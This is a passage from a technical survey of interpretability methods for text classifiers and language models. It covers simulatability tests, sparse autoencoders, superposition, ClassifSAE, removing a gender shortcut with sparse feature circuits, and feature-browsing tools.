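Toker and colleagues also report that Llama and GPT-4o respond less to race, gender and age than the fine-tuned models do, which they think may be due to the developers' safety training. Their CV results fit this pattern, but in the workplace violence data GPT-4o was the most sensitive to race of all five models, at 0.72, compared with 0.48 for the effect built into the data.

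### Predicting the classifier from its explanation

An accurate explanation can still be useless to its reader. Simulatability tests measure how much an explanation helps by asking readers to predict the classifier's output on new texts, with and without it. A good result doesn't establish that the explanation is faithful, because a false one can also help people predict most labels. For example, an explanation citing Windows vocabulary would help them predict the output of the network that actually relies on ".ca".

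Such tests need many participants, so *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) replaces people with language models, mainly GPT-4o-mini. The language model, called the simulator, first gets a description of the task and, in some versions, a list of the factors that matter for each class. It then sees 20 texts with the classifier's predictions, sometimes with the factors behind each prediction. Finally, it predicts the classifier's labels for 20 new texts, which come without explanations. The classifier mislabels about half of the 40 texts, so a simulator that always gave the true label would score about 50%.

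They compared several ways of extracting factors from the last layer before the output, across four datasets and more than 23,000 experimental settings. To describe a factor, they usually listed the five words that activated it most. The overall ranking was:

1. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which builds each hidden state by adding factors together and never subtracting them
2. Sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis, tied
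3. The network's raw coordinates
4. No explanation at all
5. PCA
6. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a close relative of PCA

Explanations based on PCA and SVD were worse than no explanation, although SVD did well on several measures of how faithfully the factors preserve the network's information. Poché and colleagues suggest that the successful methods help because only a few of their factors are active in each text.

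The explanations made a clear difference only when the researchers hid the class names, for example by replacing "surgeon" with "Class_0". With the real names, GPT-4o-mini apparently classified the texts itself and made little use of the explanations.

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested this further with newer simulators and additional datasets. The broad ranking held, and three of the four simulators did slightly better with explanations. But simulators that were given only the task and the class names scored above 70% on several datasets. The classifier had misclassified half the texts, so these simulators must have predicted at least 40% of its mistakes without any information about it, evidently because some texts are hard for both language models and classifiers.

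The content of the explanation often made no difference. In a task where the classes were dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the main factor for dentists with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another used "Scholarship" and "Professor", and marked the factor as evidence against the class. The average score was 71.2% with either method.

Hiding the class names created a new problem. Poché and colleagues added a deliberately empty explanation whose only concepts were the classes themselves. It shows the simulator that Class_0 goes with the concept "surgeon", but gives no information about how the classifier recognises one. This explanation scored highest of all when the names were hidden, which is another case of label leakage, this time in the evaluation. The 2025 ranking may therefore partly reward methods whose word lists give away the class names.

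They recommend including an empty explanation like this one as a baseline, using more of the classifier's mistakes, and choosing tasks that the simulator can't easily solve on its own. Explanations helped most on a dataset of similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators did worse without help. The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger models might make better use of explanations, though they might also solve the task better without them. Neither study compared the rankings with those of human readers.

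## Extracting factors from a language model's hidden states

Ager's thesis ended with the question of whether its method would work on BERT. Testing this requires first choosing which of BERT's many vectors should represent a document.

### Choosing a layer and a token

With BERT, a document is usually represented by the top-layer vector of the marker at the start of the text. This doesn't work for left-to-right models such as Meta's Llama, because each token's vector draws only on the text up to that point. Only the last token's vector can reflect the whole document, and it mostly serves to predict the next word. A prompt can make use of this. To represent a banana, *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings* gives the model a sentence that begins "The description of the term" and ends "in one word is", then takes the last token's vector. Since the next word would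 have to summarize the banana, the vector used to predict it should do so as well.

The alternative is to combine the vectors of all the tokens. Averaging them is simple but dilutes anything that a long review mentions only once.

There is no general rule for choosing the layer. Early layers tend to mostly represent individual words, and the last ones are specialised for predicting the next token, so many researchers use one in between. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses layer 50 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. The safest approach is to try several layers and compare the results on held-out texts.

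Labels need more care with hidden states than with document vectors. A classifier trained on single token vectors to detect "scary" can succeed by recognising the token itself, so the resulting direction may represent the word instead of the property. Hidden states also have many more dimensions than Ager's vectors, which had at most 200. With 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate a few thousand documents perfectly, even if the labels are random. A good fit on the training documents is therefore not evidence that the hidden states encode the property.

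Another problem is that in many transformers a few coordinates are far larger than the rest for nearly every text. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1), for example, have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, but without the first coordinate it would be 0. Any method that compares documents by angle would treat them as near duplicates. A linear classifier is less vulnerable because it can give the large coordinate a small weight. The usual remedy is to subtract each coordinate's mean and divide by its standard deviation.

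### Decision trees on BERT's coordinates

Cao, Han and Chung (2024), in *PEACH*, built decision trees on BERT and four other pretrained models. They proceed as follows:

1. They fine-tune the model on the labelled texts and take one vector per document, which for BERT is the marker's 768 numbers.
2. They group coordinates that rise and fall together across documents, and replace each group with its average. This usually leaves between 10 and 100 features.
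3. They train a decision tree on these features.
4. They illustrate each node of the tree with a word cloud, which shows the most distinctive words in the documents that reach that node.

For RoBERTa and BERT, the trees were about as accurate as the models they came from. Averaged over nine datasets, RoBERTa scored 86.5% and its trees 86.3%. BERT scored 85.1% and its trees 85.7%, but an oddly low score on one set of questions lowered BERT's average. ELMo, an older model that is not a transformer, scored 68.8%, but its trees scored only 56.9%.

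This only partly answers Ager's question, because fine-tuning had already arranged the vectors to make the classes easy to separate, as in the networks Ager trained to classify. The trees could also be up to 95 levels deep, and nobody can follow a decision through dozens of tests on averaged coordinates.

The word clouds don't solve this because they describe the documents at a node, not the feature the node tests. A node could split film reviews by how many negations they contain, and its cloud would still show words such as "funny" and "romantic".

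Cao and colleagues asked 26 computer science students to compare the trees with explanations from LIME and a related method. The students preferred the trees in 85% to 96% of comparisons, which shows that they liked the presentation. But they couldn't check whether the trees matched what BERT does, and the accuracy comparison doesn't show this either.

### Ranking foods by taste

Schockaert's group at Cardiff returned to the original aim of ranking things, this time using language models. They focused on perceptual properties, which are difficult for any method based on word counts because people rarely state the obvious. For example, "green banana" is a more common phrase than "yellow banana" because writers mention the colour only when it is unusual.

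Chatterjee, Gajbhiye and Schockaert (2023), in *Cabbage Sweeter than Cake?*, used a dataset of 590 foods that twelve trained tasters had rated on six dimensions. They ranked the foods by the probability that GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model from 2020, gave to a word such as "sweet" after "[food] tastes". They compared the results with those from DeBERTa, a relative of BERT much smaller than GPT-3, which they had fine-tuned on everyday properties of objects.

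Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert (2024), in *Ranking Entities along Conceptual Space Dimensions with LLMs*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to answer questions such as "Does banana taste sweeter than chicken?" and combined the answers into a ranking. The table shows each ranking's correlation with the tasters' ranking:

| Dimension | GPT-3, largest version | DeBERTa, fine-tuned | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
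| Sweet | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Salty | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Sour | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Bitter | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Umami | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Fatty | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

GPT-3 made some strange mistakes when ranking foods by sweetness. It put cooked green cabbage 49th, though the tasters had put it 512th, and crackers with Nutella 324th instead of 5th.

More interestingly, Kumar and colleagues improved Llama's taste comparisons by training it only on numerical facts, such as the lengths of rivers and the populations of countries. Before fine-tuning, Llama got 51% of the comparisons right, where guessing would give 50%. Afterwards it got about 64.5% right, and training on a smaller set of such facts gave about 68%. Adding ratings of rocks, films and books to the full set raised accuracy to 71%, slightly above GPT-4's 70%. River lengths contain no information about the taste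 of food, so the model must have had that information already, and training made it easier to extract.

The same approach worked on films. *The Shining*, *The Silence of the Lambs* and *The Exorcist* ranked highest for "scary", and *Driving Miss Daisy* was among the bottom ten. The approach did badly on practical judgement, ranking a spaceship as the best vehicle for a long family trip.

Comparing pairs gives no vector for the factor and is very slow with thousands of items. *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings*, the group's 2025 paper, therefore scores each food's sweetness by the dot product of its vector with the vector for "a very sweet food". Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B got 53.5% of taste comparisons right with this method. Its vectors for descriptions lay in a different region from its vectors for foods, so comparing them revealed little. After fine-tuning,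 mostly on examples of 123 properties such as "long river", accuracy rose to 72.6%.

This was slightly better on taste than asking GPT-4.1, a much larger model from 2025, to compare the foods directly. The two were close on films, at 71.1% and 72.1%, but GPT-4.1 was far better on numerical facts and physical properties.

The scores also measure degree fairly well. Across all 590 foods, their correlation with the tasters' sweetness ratings was 0.75, although the method scored coffee with sugar much too high and cola too low. However, fine-tuning changed the model's vectors, so the original model may not have contained the same directions.

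### Factors as directions

Using a dot product to measure sweetness assumes that sweetness is a direction in the vector space. The linear representation hypothesis is that language models represent many or most factors as directions. Under the strong form of the hypothesis, the model also uses these directions, so moving a hidden state along one should change the output accordingly.

There is good evidence for the weaker claim. Linear classifiers recover many properties from hidden states, and the taste scores come from a dot product with a single vector. To test the stronger claim, researchers have to change the hidden states. They have shifted the topic or tone of generated text by adding directions to them.

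Some factors are exceptions because they run in a circle instead of along a line. Chatterjee and colleagues chose taste partly because its dimensions are linear, whereas hue runs from red through green and blue back to red. Language models can represent the days of the week in a similar circle. A direction pointing at Monday gives Tuesday and Sunday the same score, because both are next to Monday, so a second direction is needed to distinguish them. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) mention in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* that others have found groups of features that form such multi-dimensional shapes. A readable component for such a factor would have to be a plane rather than a single number.

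### Three factors in two dimensions

A space with 4,096 dimensions can have at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but a language model presumably distinguishes far more factors than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent these factors with directions that are not all at right angles, which works because only a few factors are present in any one text.

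Suppose a model has two dimensions for three factors, and places their directions 120 degrees apart:

scary = (1, 0), romantic = (−0.5, 0.87), funny = (−0.5, −0.87)

A film's hidden state is the sum of the directions for the film's factors. The next layer reads a factor by taking the dot product of the hidden state with that factor's direction and setting negative results to zero.

| Film | Hidden state | Scary | Romantic | Funny |
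| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scary only | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Scary and romantic | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a film has one factor, the model identifies it perfectly. When a film has two, the model finds the right factors but at half strength, and it cannot distinguish a film with all three from a film with none. These errors matter more when the factors are common. If each factor occurs independently in half of all films, half of the films have at least two, and the model often gets them wrong. Only 0.7% of films have more than one factor if each occurs in 5% of films.

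In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five factors of differing importance into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When all the factors were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the others. When each factor was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the factors in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

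*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition (2025)* points out that nobody can measure superposition exactly in a real language model, because doing so requires knowing the true factors.

Superposition is another reason single coordinates are unreadable. Rotating the axes back would have fixed the four-film example, but no rotation can help here, because there are three factors and only two axes. The word-direction method can still find all three factors, since it can have more directions than dimensions.

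### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for overlapping directions without any labels. It takes a hidden state x and computes

a = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The first equation is the encoder, which produces one activation per feature and uses ReLU to replace negative values with zero. The second is the decoder, which rebuilds the hidden state by summing the columns of W_dec, each multiplied by its feature's activation. These columns are the feature directions. An SAE usually has several times as many features as the hidden state has dimensions.

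The language model itself stays fixed. Training adjusts only the SAE's weights, to minimise a loss that *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders (2026)* gives in its standard form:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i a_i

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total activation and so favours reconstructing each hidden state from few features. SAEs trained this way normally keep each decoder column at length 1. Otherwise, training could make the penalty very small by combining tiny activations with very long columns.

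The three-factor space shows why a charge on activation can find the right directions. Suppose each film has exactly one factor, at strength 1. One possible SAE uses the three true directions. Another uses the axes, with separate features for right, left, up and down because activations can't be negative. Both can rebuild every film perfectly, but they need different amounts of activation:

| Film | Hidden state | Activation with true directions | Activation with axes |
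| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scary | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Romantic | (−0.5, 0.87) | 1 | 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37 |
| Funny | (−0.5, −0.87) | 1 | 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37 |
| Total | | 3 | 3.73 |

With λ = 0.1, the total loss is 0.30 for the true directions and 0.37 for the axes, so training prefers the true ones.

The penalty also makes activations too small, an effect researchers call shrinkage. For the scary film, an activation of a gives a loss of (1 − a)² + 0.1a, which is lowest at a = 0.95, so the SAE represents the film as slightly less scary than it is.

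TopK SAEs avoid shrinkage by dropping the penalty. They keep the k largest activations, set the rest to zero, and train on the reconstruction error. With k = 1, the axes could rebuild the romantic film only as (0, 0.87), with a squared error of 0.25, while the true directions would rebuild it exactly. But k is the same for every input, so a simple sentence gets as many features as a complicated one.

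Overlapping directions cause errors even when the SAE has learned them correctly. For example, a film with a scariness of 1 and a romance of 0.3 has the hidden state (0.85, 0.26). If the encoder uses the three true directions as its weights, with no bias, it computes 0.85 for scary, −0.20 for romantic and −0.65 for funny. ReLU then sets the negative values to zero, so the SAE represents the film as fairly scary with no romance. Learned encoder weights can reduce such errors, but the SAE can still easily miss weak factors.

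Sparse directions may also differ from the ones people would name. Suppose scariness and gore have directions at right angles but always occur together, each at strength 1. Two features would need a total activation of 2 to represent them, while one feature halfway between them would need 1.41. Training would therefore merge the two, so correlated factors are a problem here too.

Some features end up dead, meaning they never activate on any input. A dead feature contributes nothing to the output, so it gets no gradient from the ordinary loss and training doesn't change it. O'Neill and colleagues therefore add an auxiliary term to the loss. They use the most promising dead features to produce an estimate ê of the SAE's reconstruction error e = x − x̂, and the term is a small multiple of ‖e − ê‖². This trains dead features to reconstruct the part of the hidden state that the other features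 don't. None of their SAEs had any dead features at the end of training.

### Labels first or directions first

The word-direction method starts with a name and looks for a direction that fits. The question-based embeddings of Oda and colleagues also start with the meaning. An SAE finds the directions first, and someone then has to work out what they mean.

An SAE doesn't start with named factors, so it can find ones that no single word identifies, such as a humorous style. However, the description later given to each factor is a guess and may be wrong or too broad. Starting with a word can also give a direction a poor name, as with the romance cluster containing "cute", but each direction then has a known connection to a word in the texts.

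Independent component analysis (ICA) also finds factors without being given their names. It assumes that each vector x is a weighted sum of independent factors s, x = As, and estimates a matrix that recovers s from x. Most versions first remove the correlations between coordinates, then rotate the result to make the components as non-Gaussian as possible.

| | Word directions | ICA | SAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
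| Source of the names | Words in the documents | Added afterwards | Added afterwards |
| Largest number of components | One per candidate word | One per dimension | Chosen by the builder |
| Training favours | Predicting whether a word occurs | Independent components | Few active features per input |
| Value when a factor is absent | A low score | Often small, rarely exactly zero | Ideally zero |

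In the three-factor space, ICA could return only two components, so it would miss at least one factor or mix several together. If superposition is common, this limitation is the main argument for SAEs. However, ICA has fewer settings to choose and takes less compute, and ICA and SAEs tied when Poché and colleagues tested how well factors help a language model predict a classifier's output.

### Sparse features for whole documents

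Some models turn a whole sentence or document into one vector, called an embedding, mainly for search. An SAE trained on these embeddings is the closest modern counterpart to Ager's disentangled document vectors, because there is no need to choose which token's hidden state to use.

O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on OpenAI embeddings of 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts. Each embedding had 1,536 numbers. The SAEs had two to nine times as many features, of which 16 to 128 could be active at once. The features ranged from narrow scientific topics to criticism of theories. Larger SAEs often split a broad feature into several narrower ones. Doubling the number of features reduced the reconstruction error by only about 8% to 12%.

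To test the features, O'Neill and colleagues had GPT-4o label each one, and a smaller model then used the label to predict whether the feature was active on six new abstracts. The median correlation with the true answers was 0.85 to 0.98 for astronomy and 0.65 to 0.71 for computer science. *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure* reports that SAEs on embeddings get higher scores than SAEs on a language model's activations. But they chose the three abstracts where the feature was inactive at random, which favours labels that are too broad, as in the "freezer" example.

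Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, used a sparse autoencoder to expand the 1,024-number embeddings of 3.8 million Wikipedia sentences into 12,288 features, with 32 active per sentence. The autoencoder captured 93% of the variance in the embeddings, and 0.74% of its features were dead.

Many of the features are very specific, such as those for the Ramones, rhyme schemes and the number 21. Another responds to "Ajax" whether the sentence is about the football club, the warship or the Greek hero. It seems to track a string of letters rather than a meaning, so a tree that used it to identify sports articles would also pick up articles about naval history.

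Most features are also rare, with the typical one active in about one sentence in 100,000, or roughly 38 in the whole collection. A shallow tree has only a few tests, so it needs factors that cover many documents. Ager's clusters, such as the one for horror, were much broader.

Shin and Kim also changed the embedding of a search query about updated safety guidelines for machinery operators by setting its "Industrial Safety" feature to zero. The top-ranked sentence fell to ninth place, and sentences about changes to regulations rose. This is only one query, and some of the change may come from reconstruction error because the search used a rebuilt embedding.

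### Combining features across tokens

The other approach is to run an SAE on every token and combine the activations. Jiang and colleagues used an existing SAE with 65,536 features, of which 61,521 had descriptions. For each document, they kept each feature's highest activation across all tokens. The texts can come from any source, because Llama only processes them. The features describe the texts as Llama represents them, so they don't explain a different model that wrote or classified those texts.

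One experiment tested whether the features could identify known differences between sets of documents. For descriptions of films from different genres, the five features whose frequency differed most scored 0.75 on average, where 1 means that the feature's description matches the true difference and 0.5 means that it is related. Some feature descriptions were only indirectly right. For example, one of the top features for answers written in an "organized" tone was about transitions between questions and answers in educational texts.

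They also hid ten artificial texts, including Croatian ones full of emojis, among 990 ordinary texts. Searching for unusual pairs of features recovered the hidden patterns, while a language model given the same texts found them only some of the time. When they compared the answers of different AI models, the SAE method cost between an eighth and a half as much as having a language model look for the differences.

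Taking the highest activation favours long documents. If a feature activates by accident on one token in a thousand, it will appear in about 10% of 100-token texts but 86% of 2,000-token texts. Anyone comparing documents of different lengths would need to correct for this.

Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, added up the activations instead. They trained SAEs with 32,768 features, 16 of them active per token, on the token vectors of search models. They then treated the features as words and searched with BM25, the standard word-matching method. Sums worked slightly better than maxima, probably because repeated activations are informative.

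This matched or beat the original models' own single-vector search, although the SAEs were never trained on search tasks. Clavié and colleagues report that an earlier system, which used features of single document vectors, lost much of the original model's accuracy. So token features seem to preserve more of the content, but they require processing every token.

### Browsing the features

Ager could read through a few hundred cluster labels, but an SAE with tens of thousands of features has too many to read through. People usually search for a known concept or look at features one at a time, and neither method helps much if you don't know what to look for.

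O'Neill and colleagues grouped features into families, each with a broad parent that is active on many texts and narrower children that are active on fewer. These families would also suit a shallow decision tree, which could use the parents and leave the children for closer inspection.

In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) present Concept Explorer, a tool that arranges features on maps at several levels of detail. They tried it on 36,864 features of SmolLM2, a small language model. GPT-5-mini described each feature from the 16 passages that activated it most, and another model turned the descriptions into embeddings. Concept Explorer connects similar descriptions and follows random paths between them. The points that the paths visit most often become landmarks on a less detailed map. Selecting a landmark shows the features around it, so a user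 can go from punctuation in general to a rare feature for dashes and list markers.

The maps place features by the similarity of their descriptions, not by how close their directions are or whether they are active on the same texts. Two features with the same vague description will therefore be neighbours even if they do different things in the model. The descriptions that Marcílio-Jr and Eler print from one region show the problem. Several are nearly identical descriptions of arrows, bullets and menu symbols. Another describes tokens as different as "yaml", "compile", "eyes" and "nasal" as short labels. That feature may have no single meaning, but it still gets a fluent description and a place on the map. Marcílio-Jr and Eler demonstrated the tool on their own examples and did not test whether it helps other people find or understand features.

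## Explaining the decisions of large language models

Testing whether a language model uses an extracted feature is easiest when the model works as a classifier, because it then gives each text one answer from a small set.

### Features trained to copy a model's labels

An ordinary SAE tries to represent everything in a hidden state, including a lot that has nothing to do with the label. Le Bail and colleagues designed a variant, ClassifSAE, that gathers the information relevant to the label in a few features:

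1. The language model classifies every text. The program stores the label it chose and one hidden state per text, taken from BERT's start marker or, for left-to-right models, from the last token before the answer.
2. A TopK SAE learns to rebuild these hidden states with ten active features per text.
3. At the same time, a linear classifier learns to predict the language model's label from a small subset of the features.
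4. A penalty discourages features from being active on too many texts.
5. After training, the program keeps only the subset and discards the other features.

Training minimises

0.01 · L_SAE + L_class + 0.01 · L_cap

L_SAE is the SAE's reconstruction error plus a term to prevent dead features. L_class is the linear classifier's error in predicting the language model's labels. Because these labels include the model's mistakes, the features have to account for those as well.

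L_cap sets a soft limit on how often a feature is active, which was 10% of texts in the experiments. In a batch of 500 texts, a feature can be active on 50 without penalty. If it is active on 80, the 30 weakest activations add to the loss. Without this limit, some features were active on a large part of the dataset and tended to be correlated with one another.

Le Bail and colleagues tested seven language models, from BERT with 110 million parameters to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The four tasks were to identify news topics, the sentiment of film reviews, the sentiment of tweets, and offensive tweets. They fine-tuned the five smaller models. For the two largest, they kept the weights fixed and trained only a sequence of vectors to add to the input. They set each method they compared to extract 20 features, which they call concepts.

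ClassifSAE was much faster than its main competitors because it doesn't need to run any part of the language model during training. On the news data with Llama, it took 14 minutes, compared with 84 for HI-Concept, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024.

### Influence and coherence

To measure influence, Le Bail and colleagues removed one concept at a time and counted how often the label changed, considering only texts where that concept was active. To measure coherence, they introduced a score called ConceptSim:

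ConceptSim(j) = the average of cos( e(s), e(s′) ) over all pairs of texts s and s′ that activate concept j

Here e(s) is the vector that a separate embedding model gives to text s. If three texts activate a concept and their pairwise similarities are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, ConceptSim is 0.4. Very weak activations are often noise, so the program first divides each concept's activations into a low and a high group and counts only the high group as active.

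The overall score is an average weighted towards concepts with more pairs, which keeps a concept active on three nearly identical texts from raising the score a lot. Le Bail and colleagues then standardise the result for each dataset, so that 0 means the texts are no more alike than randomly chosen texts.

| Method | BERT, labels changed | BERT, coherence | Llama, labels changed | Llama, coherence |
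| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent component analysis | 2.5% | 0.01 | 3.7% | 0.04 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.6% | 0.25 | 2.4% | 0.39 |
| HI-Concept | 29.7% | 0.18 | 7.3% | 0.10 |
| Ordinary TopK SAE | 2.0% | 0.31 | 16.0% | 0.07 |
| ClassifSAE | 9.9% | 0.45 | 17.6% | 0.37 |

On BERT, removing one of HI-Concept's concepts changed the label three times as often as removing one of ClassifSAE's, but ClassifSAE's concepts were much more coherent. On Llama, ClassifSAE's concepts were both more influential and more coherent, but HI-Concept's had more influence on the other six models.

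HI-Concept's concepts were active on 39% of texts for BERT and 61% for Llama, compared with about 10% for ClassifSAE. A concept that is active on most texts can hardly describe a particular kind of text.

The 29.7% average also calls for some caution, because HI-Concept's training rewards concepts whose removal changes the output, which is what the test measures. HI-Concept also trains a small network to turn the concepts back into a hidden state, and this network could increase the effect of removing a concept. Results also varied widely between tasks. On BERT, HI-Concept's figure was 53% for news topics but only 1.7% for offensive tweets, where ClassifSAE reached 10.3%.

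A low figure can also mean that several concepts support the same label. Le Bail and colleagues checked this on news topics by removing more and more of the concepts associated with each class. Accuracy fell steadily with ClassifSAE. With an ordinary SAE, it fell much less at first and dropped as far only when all the concepts for the class were gone, which suggests that the ordinary SAE's concepts overlapped more.

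ConceptSim barely distinguishes between the methods on film reviews, where every method scored between 0.29 and 0.31 on every model before standardisation. Both HI-Concept and the ordinary SAE scored slightly higher than ClassifSAE on film reviews for three of the seven models, although Le Bail and colleagues write that ClassifSAE's concepts were more coherent for every combination of model and task.

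The embedding model probably responds more to what a review is about than to whether it is positive. A concept for scathing reviews would then score poorly because it groups reviews of very different films, although people would understand it at once. Le Bail and colleagues used an embedding model instead of asking people to judge these concepts because human ratings are hard to reproduce. They cite earlier work in which a similar measure agreed well with people's judgements.

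### A basketball report labelled as world news

In one example, a version of Pythia, a family of open language models, labelled a report of Lithuania beating the United States at Olympic basketball as world news instead of sport. Three ClassifSAE concepts were active, two associated with sport and one with world news. The news agency mark "(AFP) AFP" had strongly activated the world news concept. Le Bail and colleagues think this is because the mark often appears in world news.

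This is the same kind of shortcut as the Canadian email addresses in Ager's example, and a proxy tree fitted to the model's outputs could easily miss it. But the evidence that the agency's mark caused the mistake is indirect. A gradient method estimated how much each word contributed to the concept, and Le Bail and colleagues describe such estimates as noisy. Deleting "(AFP) AFP" and classifying the report again would be a simple test.

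The main experiments also used only the second-to-last layer, or for BERT and DeBERTa the last one before the output. By that layer, a model has done most of the computation that determines its label, so the concepts can show what the remaining layers use but not how the model derived those concepts from the words. When Le Bail and colleagues tried other layers in two of the models, the concepts generally preserved fewer of the model's labels in earlier layers.

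### Removing gender from a profession classifier

If removing features corrects a specific kind of mistake, the effect is harder to dismiss as damage to the hidden state. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, on a classifier that could use people's gender to predict their profession.

The classifier was built on the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters. The classifier's training data were short biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test set contained equal numbers of biographies of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

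To find the features behind its decisions, they trained SAEs throughout the network. Besides attention, each transformer layer has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token's vector separately. They used one SAE for the attention output, one for the MLP output and one for the hidden state.

Ablating every feature separately would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimate the effects from the gradient. Let m be a measure of the classifier's output, such as its error on a biography, and let a be a feature's activation. Suppose m rises by 1 for every unit of a above 1 and doesn't respond to a below that, and a is currently 3. Removing the feature by setting a to 0 lowers m by 2. The gradient at 3 is 1, which gives an estimated change of 1 × (0 − 3) = −3. Marks and colleagues instead average the gradient over points between 0 and the current activation. In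 this example, ten points give an average of about 0.6 and a better estimate of −1.8.

This produced a list of 67 features that affected the classifier's accuracy. For each feature, Marks and colleagues read passages that activated it and looked at which words it made more or less likely. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant to the profession and set them to zero. Many of these concerned gender, such as a feature that promoted words associated with women in biographies of women.

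| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy on female professors and male nurses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.5% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 73.2% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 52.3% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 84.5% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 91.1% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 93.6% |

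The second column shows how often the classifier gave the answer that the person's gender would suggest, and 50% would mean it ignored gender. Because the four groups are the same size, the last column equals the first (accuracy on profession) minus the second (agreement with gender), plus 50 points.

The original classifier was right about only one in four female professors and male nurses. After the features were removed, it was right about more than four in five. General damage to the hidden states would be unlikely to produce that improvement, so the removed features must have been part of how the classifier used gender. A successful probe for gender would only have shown that the hidden states contained the information.

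Marks and colleagues then retrained the classifier on the original biographies, where gender still predicted the profession perfectly, but the classifier's agreement with gender fell slightly further. If gender had still been easy to detect in the hidden states, the classifier would probably have relied on it again. This is a better result than Elazar and Goldberg found for adversarial training, after which a new classifier could still recover the attribute, but it doesn't prove that all the information about gender was gone.

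The neurons did worse even though Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to select those that contributed most to the agreement with gender. They found almost none of the neurons interpretable, so a person could not have made the selection. Neurons may still have more potential than this comparison suggests, judging by the title of *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026).

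Marks and colleagues present the method as a way to remove a shortcut without knowing in advance what it is. In this experiment, though, they had set up the gender shortcut and also judged which features to remove. People who didn't know about the shortcut might have kept some of the features related to it or removed useful ones.

They also tested how many features it takes to account for a model's behaviour, using sentences in which the verb has to agree with the subject. They kept a chosen set of features C, replaced everything else with its average value, and calculated

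share explained = ( m(C) − m(∅) ) / ( m(M) − m(∅) )

Here m is the model's preference for the correct verb, M is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything replaced by averages. If m is 3 for the chosen features, 5 for M and 1 for ∅, the share is (3 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

Fewer than 100 components explained most of the performance, while explaining half of it with neurons took about 1,500. But some of those components were the parts of the hidden states that the SAEs could not reconstruct, which have no interpretation. For one type of sentence, Marks and colleagues kept the set small enough to annotate by hand, and its 86 components explained only 21% of the performance.

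### Finding features that accompany mistakes

Marks and colleagues could read all 67 features, but an engineer diagnosing a classifier's mistakes may start with thousands. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that helps engineers choose which features to look at first. Kerrigan and colleagues demonstrated it on a BERT model that sorts news into world, sport, business, and science and technology, using an SAE with 6,144 features.

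For each feature, SAEfarer counts how often each combination of true and predicted label occurs among the texts that activate it. The user can rank features by the share of these texts that show a particular mistake, such as science articles that the model labels as business. If a feature is active on 50 articles and 10 of them are mistakes of this kind, its score is 20%. Searching for sports articles labelled as world news might have brought up a feature for the "AFP" mark.

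The ranking counts a feature as active no matter how weakly it activates. For example, one feature's strongest activations were all about nuclear weapons, while its weaker ones were about international conflict more generally. An article could therefore count towards the score of a feature that has little to do with the article.

Five doctoral students who work on interpretability each spent half an hour trying SAEfarer on the news classifier. They generally liked it and found the rankings useful, but some of the features made no sense to them. They also wanted to see whole articles instead of excerpts. In some cases the model's mistake looked reasonable, and they couldn't tell from the excerpt whether the model or the original label was wrong.

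Kerrigan and colleagues point out that these rankings only show correlations. A feature for company names might be common in misclassified science articles because articles about technology companies are hard to classify, even if the model doesn't use that feature. Researchers can use SAEfarer to choose which features to remove in an experiment, but they still have to run the experiment to find out whether the model uses them.

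### When there is no label

Chat assistants mostly write text, so it is less clear what counts as a decision. The model chooses each token from tens of thousands of possibilities, and a recommendation or a refusal may take hundreds of tokens. Researchers usually simplify the problem by picking one token and asking which features led the model to produce it.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published a method called attribution graphs for explaining a language model's decisions. The method first builds a replacement model, a copy of the language model in which readable features replace the MLPs (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025, *Circuit Tracing*).

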